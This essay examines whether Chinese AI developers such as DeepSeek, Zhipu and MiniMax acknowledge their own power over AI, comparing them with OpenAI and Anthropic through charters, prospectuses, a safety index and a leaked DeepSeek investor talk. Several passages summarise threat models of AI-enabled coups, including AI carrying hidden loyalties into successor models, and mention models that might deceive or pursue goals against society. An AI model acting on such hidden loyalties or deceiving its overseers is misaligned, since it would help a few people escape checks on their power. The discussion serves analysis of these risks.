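# Why Chinese AI developers do not discuss their own power over AI

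## What counts as a developer discussing its own power over AI?

A handful of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and most of them are American or Chinese. The American developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both warned publicly that AI could put too much power in too few hands, possibly including those of AI companies. Chinese developers appear to say little like this about themselves. How accurate that impression is depends partly on what counts as discussing one's own power. An executive who attacks monopolies, a firm that caps its own profits and a firm that tells the public to be wary of it are all addressing power, but only the last is admitting something uncomfortable about itself.

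Eight Chinese developers matter most here:

- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund and offers its models for download; its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has spoken publicly about restraint.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which develops the Qwen models.
- Baidu, the search company, which develops the Ernie models.
- Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, which develops the GLM models.
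- Moonshot, a Beijing start-up known for its Kimi chatbot and models.
- MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up that builds language and video models.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, which develops the Hunyuan models.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which runs the Doubao chatbot.

### Four kinds of developer power

Developer power is what a company can do because it builds and controls advanced AI. It can set how its models behave, decide who gets to use them, use the strongest ones itself before anyone else does, and collect the profit. A company may have much more of some of these powers than others.

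Power over behaviour is the easiest to document, because one company has written down how it uses that power. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long text on the character and conduct it wants from its models, which it also uses in training. The text describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. It lists seven things Claude should never do for anyone, such as helping to make biological weapons, and many more defaults. One default is that Claude should give balanced information on political questions. Business customers may switch that off, for example for a debating exercise, but only within limits that Anthropic sets. A few people at one firm thus decide how a very widely used AI model handles political argument.

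Control over access is a separate kind of power, and Chinese companies have experienced it directly. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed a gap that had let firms from countries the company does not serve, including China, buy its services through foreign subsidiaries. The rule excludes any company more than half owned by such firms, wherever it operates. Anthropic's reason was that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data and work with intelligence services. The technology site The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as firms the rule could affect. ChatGPT is also unavailable in China, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ says spurred the growth of domestic models from Alibaba and Baidu.

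A government can still overrule a developer's decisions about who may use its models. Anthropic had decided which Chinese firms could use Claude, but the US government then ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would switch off both models for every user, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic complied with the order but called it disproportionate, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

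Outsiders know least about how developers use AI internally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set out a plan to build an automated AI researcher, a system that does a growing part of the company's own research. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) expect that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of that research alongside the staff. They argue, reasonably, that people will need AI's help to make AI reliably follow human intentions, which is itself a hard research problem. But a company with such a system can use it to build the next one, and customers and competitors may not see either system until much later.

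On profit and markets, OpenAI once publicly limited how much its investors could earn. It began as a nonprofit, found that donations would not pay for frontier research, and set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP. In the operating agreement, which the legal affairs site Lawfare quotes, OpenAI told investors and employees that the duty to its mission took precedence over any obligation to make money. The promise to forgo part of the profit suggests that OpenAI expected a great deal of it.

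### When such power becomes excessive

None of this is sinister in itself. Newspapers choose what to print, and shops choose their customers. Power concentration is the narrower case in which a small group gains control over others that courts, voters, rivals or regulators can no longer check. To tell ordinary ambition from the dangerous kind, Askell and colleagues ask whether the power came through a process widely accepted as fair, whether it remains subject to elections, courts, a free press or other oversight, and whether its holder acts openly. A firm that wins customers with a better chatbot passes the first test but may still fail the other two.

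The research group Forethought has argued in detail that an AI company, or its chief executive alone, could cross that line. Its paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The AI could be loyal only to the head of an institution, it could have a hidden loyalty that one generation of models builds into the next, or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that outclasses human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking. Company heads are well placed for the last two, since they oversee training and their firms run new models internally for months before release. Forethought holds that the danger exists under both democratic and autocratic governments, so its argument also applies to Chinese developers.

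However, Forethought's scenarios require AI far beyond what existed when it wrote, and an AI's hidden or personal loyalties threaten a state only once armies and ministries have handed their work to AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so most of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious. The events of June 2026 fit his point, but they are less reassuring about the future, because Forethought worries about a company whose government no longer knows what the company has built.

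### A test for an acknowledgment

In comparing companies, a statement counts fully if the company names itself as a possible holder of excessive power. It counts partly if the company only opposes monopoly in general or limits its own profit. Warnings about criminals misusing AI or AI escaping human control do not count, even if sincere, because the developer appears in them only as the responsible party.

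General opposition to monopoly gets only half marks because any challenger can say it about the market leader without addressing its own position. A profit limit does require the developer to give something up, but it restricts only one of the four powers. A firm with capped returns can still decide what its model tells people, whom it serves and what it does with the model in private.

A statement can meet the test without naming the company. It can say "we", or "AI companies" if the speaker clearly includes their own. A signed essay by a founder or chief executive is evidence of what the company is willing to say, though somewhat weaker evidence than a document the company adopts as policy. The test measures only candour, so a company could fully meet it and still behave badly.

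### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

The oldest text is OpenAI's Charter, which the company adopted in 2018 and still had on its website in June 2026. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI commits to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

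This sentence from the Charter is nearly a full acknowledgment. In it, OpenAI foresees that it may have influence over a technology of enormous consequence, and mentions undue concentration of power. But OpenAI places the danger in the uses it might enable, and doesn't specify who would end up with the power. On a strict reading, the Charter earns partial credit, at the top of that range.

OpenAI's later statements are blunter about the power of companies in general, but not much more specific about OpenAI's own. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasts a future in which people hold decentralised power with one in which power belongs to "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". He wants democratic processes, not just AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. He grants that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it was, and that "we deserve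 an enormous amount of scrutiny". Six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki opposed concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals".

OpenAI is clearly one of the handful. Still, Altman never quite says that it might be the problem, and he presents OpenAI as the solution because it gives everyone access to its products. The Decoder pointed out that he does not offer competition among providers as the alternative to concentration, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still call the result decentralised. Euronews (2026) compared the principles with the Charter and noted another change. The Charter has a passage on OpenAI's duty to humanity and on conflicts of interest among its own staff and stakeholders, while the newer text focuses on what society must do to adapt to each new level of AI. On the strict reading, these statements are also only partial discussions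 of a developer's own power.

Anthropic goes further. In the constitution, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse its help as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". They list a global takeover by a group of people using AI, "including Anthropic employees or Anthropic itself", among the outcomes the company would consider most catastrophic. They also write that a perfectly obedient AI would be dangerous because its good conduct would depend on the good intentions of whoever gives it orders, most likely AI developers, including Anthropic. These passages fully meet the test because all three refer to Anthropic by name.

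Amodei's essay of January 26, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*, also counts as a developer discussing its own power. He ranks those who might use AI to seize or entrench power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies that are competitive in AI second, undemocratic countries with large data centres third, and "AI companies themselves" fourth. He calls this "somewhat awkward to say" for someone in his job, which shows that he includes his own firm. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted the same passage in its report on the essay. Amodei writes that the companies control data centres, train the leading models, know best how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day, whom they could use their products to brainwash. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which is meant to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is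 adequate for such firms.

By this standard, Anthropic has made the admission and OpenAI has come close to it several times. Statements by Chinese developers, and by other Western developers such as Google and Meta, should be judged no more strictly or generously.

### A statement is not a constraint

It is unclear how much any of these statements would prevent. The constitution is more likely to have an effect because Anthropic uses it in training. If the training works, a Claude model might refuse an order from a faction inside Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, finds the passage on refusing Anthropic striking and credits the company for its seriousness. But Askell and colleagues concede that Claude may not always behave as the text describes. They wrote it for the general-access models and note that some specialised models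 do not fully fit it. Where Claude's overseers disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". The company says it has internal mechanisms meant to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and it hopes to strengthen them so that outsiders can trust it more easily.

Legal commentators have focused on the title. Lawfare objects that a political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, while this one is a guide for training and steering the system. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* likewise calls it an alignment tool, not a binding statement of Anthropic's beliefs or a source of legal liability. That seems right, since Anthropic can revise the text whenever it likes and expects to do so. Amodei's essay is even less binding. He suggests that companies might publicly promise not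 to stockpile military hardware, let single individuals use vast computing power unaccountably, or turn their products into propaganda for themselves, but he offers these only as ideas worth considering.

OpenAI's history shows how easily a company can revise such words. Fortune (2026) reviewed OpenAI's filings and found that those for 2016 and 2017 described its goal as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The mission has since changed repeatedly. A critic quoted by Fortune complains that neither the foundation's version nor the business's now explicitly mentions safety, which will make it hard to hold their boards accountable for it. The campaign group Not For Private Gain tallied what survived when OpenAI restructured its business. It counts the Charter as surviving, including the promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, but not the nonprofit's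 governance of AGI. The group also lists the attorneys general's continued oversight of whether the company meets the 20 requirements they attached to the restructuring, a check that does not rely on OpenAI's word.

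## Is the silence real, and is it peculiar to China?

Company documents are firmer evidence than speeches, because managers and lawyers have usually approved them. Based on these documents, the silence looks real for some of the eight Chinese developers and unproven for the rest, and it is not clearly peculiar to China. Zhipu and MiniMax had to tell investors about their risks before selling shares in Hong Kong. Their warnings about AI cover misuse, faulty output and, in MiniMax's case, models that pursue the wrong goals, and they focus on the damage to the company's own business. By mid-2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had not published a safety framework, which is a set of rules for measuring severe risks from a company's models and acting on the results. It is unclear whether Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot or Tencent have written anything about their own power, and it is equally unclear for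 Google, Meta and several other Western firms.

### When a missing statement is evidence

Failing to find a statement is weak evidence that none exists, unless the search would probably have found one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has acknowledged its own power somewhere in writing. If a search would find such a text 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 17%. If the search would find it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%. (Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the text exists by the chance that the search would miss it.) These figures are invented to show how much the conclusion depends on where one looks.

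For Chinese companies, a thorough search means reading usage policies, risk disclosures and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model) in both Chinese and English. It should include the kinds of document in which a company would naturally discuss its own power over AI. It should also compare Chinese developers with those elsewhere, because if no developer in any country discusses its own power in a model card, the omission from a Chinese model card is not evidence of anything peculiar to China.

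OpenAI and Anthropic made their statements about their own power in a charter, a constitution and signed essays, not in safety frameworks or prospectuses, so it makes sense to look for Chinese statements in similar documents. A Chinese company without a safety framework has one fewer place to make such an admission, but a safety framework is probably not the most likely place for it. A closer counterpart to Anthropic's constitution would be a public account of how a model should behave and whose orders it should refuse.

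### What MiniMax and Zhipu told investors

A prospectus is the document a company publishes before it first sells shares to the public. Zhipu began trading on January 8, 2026, valued at about HK$55.5 billion ($7.1 billion), according to Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026). MiniMax planned to follow a day later and hoped to raise up to HK$4.2 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026).

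MiniMax warns of concentrated power in its draft prospectus, but it means power over shareholders. The founder Yan Junjie and the executive Yun Yeyi hold a class of shares with ten times the votes of those on sale to the public. MiniMax tells investors that this "limits or severely restricts" their influence, and that the company may do things they do not think are good for them. The warning is frank about weak accountability to shareholders, but it does not cover the people who use MiniMax's models or live with their effects. MiniMax mentions monopoly when discussing takeovers, noting that competition law may require it to get a purchase cleared first.

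MiniMax is more forthcoming about the dangers of AI itself than talk of Chinese silence would suggest. It lists fraud with fabricated images and voices, disinformation, loss of privacy, cyberattacks, and the difficulty of keeping more capable systems safe. It adds that advanced models could develop unexpected abilities, such as strategic planning or deception, and might pursue goals that conflict with society's interests. MiniMax is thus willing to warn investors of speculative dangers, but these warnings do not meet the test for an acknowledgment.

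The closest MiniMax and Zhipu come to discussing their own power over AI is a stock legal phrase. MiniMax warns of abusive or premature uses of AI "by us or by third parties", and Zhipu mentions misuse that it or others might commit, intentionally or not. Read literally, both companies concede that they might misuse AI on purpose, but this is weak evidence because the phrase is a catch-all and the consequences they list are lost customers, bad publicity and legal trouble. Neither company describes what it could do to other people with the technology, so the phrase earns no credit by the standard applied to OpenAI and Anthropic.

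MiniMax's disclosures do mention the four kinds of developer power, but present them differently. MiniMax describes its control over how its models behave mainly as a duty to keep out content that governments prohibit. It also warns that its products might create "undue emotional dependence", especially among minors. Its products had served more than 200 million users in total by September 2025, so this is a real form of influence, and it is close to Amodei's worry about what AI companies could do to the people they reach every day. But MiniMax attributes the dependence to users' behaviour and misuse of its products, and the risks it identifies are lawsuits and action by regulators and app stores.

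When MiniMax discusses access, it describes the power that others have over it. Apple removed an earlier version of MiniMax's chat app Talkie from the App Store in some countries for about two months from December 2024, without specifying why. The firms that rent computing capacity to MiniMax could also cut it off. MiniMax treats research, which might one day give it private use of a very strong model, as an expense that may never pay off. The company lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025 on revenue of $53.4 million, so it had little reason to warn investors that it might become too strong.

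Zhipu comes closer to recognising that society could depend on it. It tells investors that the authorities might one day classify its model platform as critical information infrastructure, a legal category for systems whose failure could endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. By mid-2025 Zhipu had more than 8,000 institutional customers, and by the time it drafted the prospectus its models were running on about 80 million phones, computers and vehicles. Yet Zhipu worries about the classification because government reviews of its purchases could bring costs and delays. Its market share was also modest. It was the second-largest developer in 2024 with only 6.6% of Chinese revenue from large models, so it would not naturally think of itself as a monopolist.

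We can infer only a little from this omission. A prospectus deals with what could hurt shareholders, and a company's power over other people hurts its shareholders only if regulators, courts or customers react to it, so a developer of any nationality might leave the subject out. Still, the omission has some significance given these companies' ambitions. Zhipu traces its founding in 2019 to the pursuit of AGI, and MiniMax tells investors that it wants AI to perform "the full range of human intellectual" tasks. A company that succeeded at either would attract the attention of every government it dealt with. Both companies warn at length about regulation, but the regulation they discuss concerns data, content, trade and investment.

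### The missing safety frameworks

The broadest comparison of what developers publish is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then awarded grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points), using fixed standards rather than ranking the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator within an area, and the institute averaged their grades. The index lists Zhipu under its international name, Z.ai.

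| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta (US) | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Zhipu (China) | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI (US) | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F | No |
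| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | No |

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. It said the three companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership, which may be why Zhipu and Alibaba still got a D- for safety frameworks. Zhipu had fallen from a D since the previous edition, and DeepSeek from a D to an F. That edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), had noted as a hopeful sign that Zhipu was working on a plan for existential risk, but in 2026 Zhipu got an F for existential safety, as did every company below the top three. The institute advised all three Chinese companies to stop leaving the matter entirely to government guidance, which it called "complete passivity".

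The governance grades are the most relevant to developer power. They cover whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, and whether employees can safely report concerns. Such rules could restrain a chief executive. The institute urged Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to each publish a governance structure and a whistleblower policy. Outsiders therefore cannot see what inside these companies would limit their power, and the companies have not made a statement about that power either.

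But while one indicator in the index records whether a company's leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, none measures whether the company admits that it could become too powerful. The institute lists "concentration of power" among the harms that its benchmarks fail to capture, along with effects on education and the environment, because many such harms are hard to quantify or trace to one company. DeepSeek's F and Anthropic's C+ therefore do not show whether either company discusses its own power.

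The grades also depend on what companies choose to reveal. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they are based mainly on public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures, with the survey as a supplement. The institute admits that a company that does little is difficult to tell from one that publishes little. Alibaba, for example, got a D- for governance even though it has two safety teams, one for its Qwen models and one for the whole group.

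A second assessment supports this. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that none of the Chinese signers had fulfilled the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies from several countries first signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, though it also called compliance elsewhere patchy. Chinese institutions can write a safety framework. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a detailed one with the safety organisation Concordia AI in July 2025, together with an analysis of the risks from Chinese and foreign models.

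Having a framework does not guarantee much restraint either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger limit. It wants OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to overrule the company's safety advisory group. It could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. The American frameworks, which Chinese companies lack, still leave the final decision to a few executives.

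### The objection to a Western lens

Chinese companies had objected to this sort of comparison before the July grades came out. In February 2026, industry insiders said that Chinese firms reduce AI risks in their own way and should be judged in their cultural context, not through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*.

They have a point about the format. A voluntary safety framework makes the most sense where the government demands little and companies must earn trust on their own. Chinese developers have to satisfy a regulator before they offer a model to the public, and may see no use in publishing a second set of promises. Some of the index's indicators also reflect its makers' priorities, which Chinese developers could fairly regard as not their own. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey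 and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

The Future of Life Institute briefed its reviewers on Chinese laws, standards and draft rules so that they would not grade by American and European assumptions. One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Low scores also do not seem peculiar to Chinese companies. Mistral, a French company, came last, and xAI, an American one, scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba.

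The objection is weaker when applied to developer power. A company does not need a Western-style framework to write that it might become too powerful. One sentence in Chinese, in a usage policy or a founder's letter, would be enough. Perhaps people in China do not worry about a private company's power, since the state can always overrule it. That would explain the silence, but the silence would still be real.

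### Other Western developers

It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral name their own power as a risk. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation and the use of models inside the company, and Meta with provisions on loss of control. It faults xAI for ignoring existential safety and Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of advanced AI. None of these findings shows a company acknowledging its own power, but the institute was not looking for that, and it does not grade Microsoft.

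Even if the other five Western companies and all eight Chinese developers turned out to be silent, that would be weak evidence of anything peculiar to China. Two of the 15 companies would have spoken, OpenAI and Anthropic, both American. If chance alone picked the two, both would be Western in 21 of the 105 possible pairs, or one time in five. On the strict reading, under which only Anthropic has fully acknowledged its power, chance would pick a Western company seven times out of 15. The two American companies are also not independent examples, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

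It would suggest instead that we also need to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic do discuss their power, and their histories gave them reasons to. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which obliged it to say what it would do with its influence if it succeeded. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a more cautious company, and had to explain why anyone should trust them with the same technology. Google, Meta and Microsoft were established businesses before they built chatbots, as were Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, so it is fairer to compare Alibaba with Google than with Anthropic. Zhipu and MiniMax are more like OpenAI because they are young companies that set out to build general AI, which makes their silence more significant.

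### Where the record is incomplete

The index and the two prospectuses don't show whether Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent are silent too. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are publicly listed, and their annual reports discuss risks much as a prospectus does. Those reports, and all eight companies' Chinese-language usage policies and model cards, are the most obvious places still to check.

A keyword search would be a start, but somebody also has to read the texts. The natural Chinese search terms are 垄断 (monopoly), 权力集中 (concentration of power) and 控制 (control). In company documents, a search is likely to return irrelevant passages, with monopoly turning up in discussions of competition law and control in discussions of share ownership, as in MiniMax's draft. It is just as likely to miss an admission, since a company can discuss its own power without using these terms. None of the statements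 quoted from OpenAI and Anthropic uses the word monopoly.

A reader who commented on the article by Elmgren and colleagues called it highly misleading and pointed out that DeepSeek and other major companies had published accounts of their safety work in July 2025. These accounts describe how the companies carried out the safety commitments that 17 Chinese developers signed in December 2024, and are on a website of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Because the companies wrote them about safety and for a Chinese audience, they are a far better place than a prospectus to look for remarks about the companies' power.

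The prospectuses describe the two companies as of the end of 2025, and the index ends in early June 2026, so anything a company has published since could change the conclusion.

Almost no one outside AI companies can read their internal documents, in America or in China, so the public cannot tell whether staff at DeepSeek or Alibaba discuss what their company could do with a much stronger model. If they do, their public silence is due to caution, and the people to ask about it are those who decide what the company may publish. If they do not, they may not think the subject is important, and the silence would need a different explanation.

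## How close have Chinese founders and researchers come to the subject?

People at Chinese AI companies have come closer to the subject in interviews and speeches than their companies have in prospectuses. The founders of DeepSeek and MiniMax, and the manager who leads Alibaba's Qwen language models, have spoken against a future in which a few keep AI for themselves. DeepSeek's founder has gone further and argued that his company must limit what it earns. None of them says in these remarks that their own company might gain too much power over other people.

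### Liang Wenfeng's 2024 interview

Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public, but in July 2024 he gave a long interview to an offshoot of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* is an annotated English translation of that interview. DeepSeek had just started a price war among Chinese developers with a model that cost about a seventieth as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

The interviewer asked what would protect DeepSeek from rivals if it gave its innovations away. Liang answered that secrecy protects a company only temporarily when a technology is this disruptive, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and what the team had learned. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", because it earns a company respect and engineers enjoy seeing others build on their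 work, and he promised that DeepSeek would not abandon it. He also wanted everyone to be able to afford AI, and said that DeepSeek's principle was neither to sell at a loss nor to make exorbitant profits.

The interview partly meets the test for an acknowledgment, because declining exorbitant profits is a modest limit on the company's own gains. But Liang was talking about business strategy. If every lead is temporary, a company has little reason to worry about its own. Yet he also said that copying takes time and money even where there are no secrets, which was why Nvidia's lead in chips remained wide. An AI developer with a similar lead could do a lot with it before anyone caught up.

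ChinaTalk also noted at the time that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned only the company's curiosity about the mystery of AGI, not safety or the stakes for humanity.

### The leaked investor meeting

Two years later, in May 2026, Liang returned to these ideas at much greater length when he spoke to investors online for three hours and 44 minutes. He had reason to think the talk was private, because the host asked the investors not to pass on sensitive figures or share recordings. But in July a transcript spread across Chinese social media.

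The document is a 42-page PDF of uncertain origin. A note in the PDF dates the recording to May 20 and the written version to July 16, according to 姚 (2026) in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. Software transcribed the audio, and an AI tidied the transcript without telling the speakers apart. Names and numbers may contain errors, according to the note. 姚 searched online for the original recording but did not find it. Feng (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek had not confirmed that the transcript was authentic.

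There is still good evidence that the transcript is genuine. For *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (2026), the *National Business Daily* reporters 李 and 温 checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, which vouched for both the meeting and the content. Another outlet, elsewhere, spent a month collecting Liang's remarks from several sources and published 52 of them in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么* (2026), including his central claim that restraint is a strategy for reaching AGI. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round, which would be an odd response to a forgery. The transcript is probably reliable about what Liang argued, but less reliable about exact words and figures.

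### Why a greedy company would lose

Liang argues that the market for AI is too large for any one company to keep to itself. An ordinary software company might have a market worth a few billion dollars a year, and giving the product away would destroy most of it. AI, he says, might eventually account for 10% of humanity's GDP, and if one company tried to keep all of that, too many others would resist and find ways to stop it. He says history would abandon DeepSeek if it tried.

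He then describes how the greedy company would lose. Suppose AI makes up 20% of GDP, and one developer aims to collect 5% of the world's GDP. A second developer with an equally good product would beat it by settling for 1%, and a third would beat the second by settling for 0.1%. Liang thinks this happens even before anyone has made any money, because a company that merely intends to take a lot will face more obstacles than one that intends to take little. But a company that takes too little cannot survive. What he calls a reasonable profit lies between these extremes.

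He concludes from this that a company needs some mechanism to limit its own gains. For DeepSeek, this means releasing its models, setting prices that recover equipment costs in about ten months, and leaving many business opportunities to others.

Liang cites OpenAI as an example of the opposite attitude, saying it believed from the start that it could monopolise the world. He expects it to keep meeting challengers, first in the United States and then in China, where companies are willing to take less. He offers no evidence about what OpenAI believed, and the charge is hard to reconcile with the company's history, because it once had a subsidiary that capped investors' profits, the sort of mechanism Liang recommends.

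Liang's percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how much a developer could take and still count as restrained by his standard. World GDP is more than $100 trillion a year, so the modest developer in his example, content with 1% of it, would collect over $1 trillion a year, more than any company's sales in 2025.

The argument also depends on rivals being able to offer the same quality, and Liang believes they can. In The Low Down's (2026) English translation of the question-and-answer session, he tells investors that developers differ only in time and cost, that three or four serious competitors in China will be enough, and that nobody will make windfall profits. But he also says in that session that AI can speed up AI research, so progress may become non-linear. A developer slightly ahead at that point could pull away from the others, and the rival willing to accept 1%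 would have nothing comparable to sell.

Even if Liang is right about profits, low prices do not reduce a company's influence and may increase it, since more people and businesses come to depend on a cheap model than on an expensive one.

### Restraint as a strategy

Liang does give up more than money. When DeepSeek's chatbot suddenly became popular around the Lunar New Year of 2025, he says, the company could have spent heavily to keep its new users and tried to become the next ByteDance or Tencent. It chose not to. An app that hundreds of millions of people open every day gives its owner a hold on what they read and buy, so this was a decision not to pursue one kind of power over the public. (The users stayed anyway. Liang says DeepSeek could not have driven them away if it had tried.)

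He explains this restraint by comparing the consumer and business markets of 2025 and 2026 to sesame seeds, and the later opportunities from AGI to a watermelon. He thinks restraint makes DeepSeek more likely to be among the companies that build AGI. He tells investors that AI may produce many trillion-scale companies and that he would be happy for DeepSeek to be one of them.

Liang's restraint doesn't commit DeepSeek to staying weak. A company can give up small advantages now because it expects a very large one later, and Liang doesn't say what DeepSeek would give up if it gained one.

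### What Liang leaves out

Liang applies the idea of monopoly to DeepSeek, saying "we" when he warns against trying to keep the benefits of AI. This is more direct than anything in the prospectuses of Zhipu and MiniMax. But the danger he describes is that DeepSeek would fail, while a full acknowledgment would address what could happen to other people if it succeeded. His argument is therefore a partial acknowledgment, because it favors limiting profit and opposes monopoly.

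Liang comes closest to discussing control when he explains how DeepSeek makes decisions. He says his authority depends on consensus. He first finds out what his colleagues want to do, and though he may steer them a little, he says he can push through only what they already agree on. If this is accurate, it is a real check on his power. Forethought's scenarios for an AI-enabled coup depend on whether a leader still needs people who can refuse to cooperate, and DeepSeek's researchers can refuse. Liang calls keeping the team together the company's only essential interest.

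However, the check may weaken as the company grows. Liang says some departments now need a stricter hierarchy, and he has already begun to introduce one. He also has a large financial stake, having put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in May, according to The Low Down. And consensus among the staff protects only the staff's view of what is right, because people outside the company have no part in it.

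Liang names nobody outside DeepSeek who could stop it from doing something harmful. He says he looked for investors whose interests matched the company's and who were least hostile to it. When explaining why DeepSeek must support itself, he says the government "won't give me a single cent". He describes DeepSeek's vision as one of great goodwill towards the world, but adds that no one has ever written it down and that each employee may understand it differently. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with its Charter, but the only statements they can compare DeepSeek's conduct with are remarks Liang did not mean to publish.

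Liang's remarks about DeepSeek's next models matter more for control than anything he says about prices. In The Low Down's translation, the first goal is "not that everyone finds them useful, but that we find them useful". A model that helps DeepSeek's researchers will help them build its successor sooner, which Liang considers the fastest route to AGI. The Low Down had also collected the same remark elsewhere, so the PDF is not the only source for it. He wants AI to learn continually, as a new employee does, and then to develop its own next version.

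This is the power to use the best models first, which OpenAI would also gain from its automated researcher. Liang presents it purely in terms of efficiency. He assures investors that DeepSeek will not release a weaker model while offering its own customers a better one. But that assurance covers models already released, and a developer gains its head start before release. At the time of the meeting, he was aiming for a new version every two or three months, so the head start would be short for now. The head start would matter more if research accelerated as he expects.

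Liang also doesn't discuss what could go wrong with such a system. ChinaTalk observed that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four-hour meeting. The biggest risk he names is that his staff might leave. A founder wouldn't naturally dwell on catastrophe in an investor meeting, and Altman and Amodei made their remarks in essays for the public. But Liang led the first two and a half hours himself and spent part of that time describing how AI would come to improve itself and eventually look after the elderly in robot bodies, so he had time to mention who would control it.

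### Chen Deli and the guardians of humanity

Another DeepSeek employee, the senior researcher Chen Deli, had already talked publicly about danger. On November 7, 2025, Chen appeared at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen with the leaders of five other technology companies from Hangzhou. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, moderated, as 贾 (2025) reported in *China Youth Daily*.

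Wang asked how openness could help AI benefit society. Chen, whom Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript* calls Victor Chen, replied with a forecast in which technology companies take on a new role at each stage:

- For the next three to five years, people and AI achieve more together than either could alone. Companies should act as evangelists and make the technology cheap and easy to use.
- In five to ten years, AI starts to replace some workers. Companies should act as whistleblowers and warn the public which jobs and skills will go first.
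- In ten to twenty years, AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order. Companies should act as "guardians of humanity", protecting human safety at a minimum and helping to reshape that order.

Reuters, in a report carried by the South African site TechCentral, translated the last role as "defender". Chen said he was an optimist about technology but a pessimist about its effect on society.

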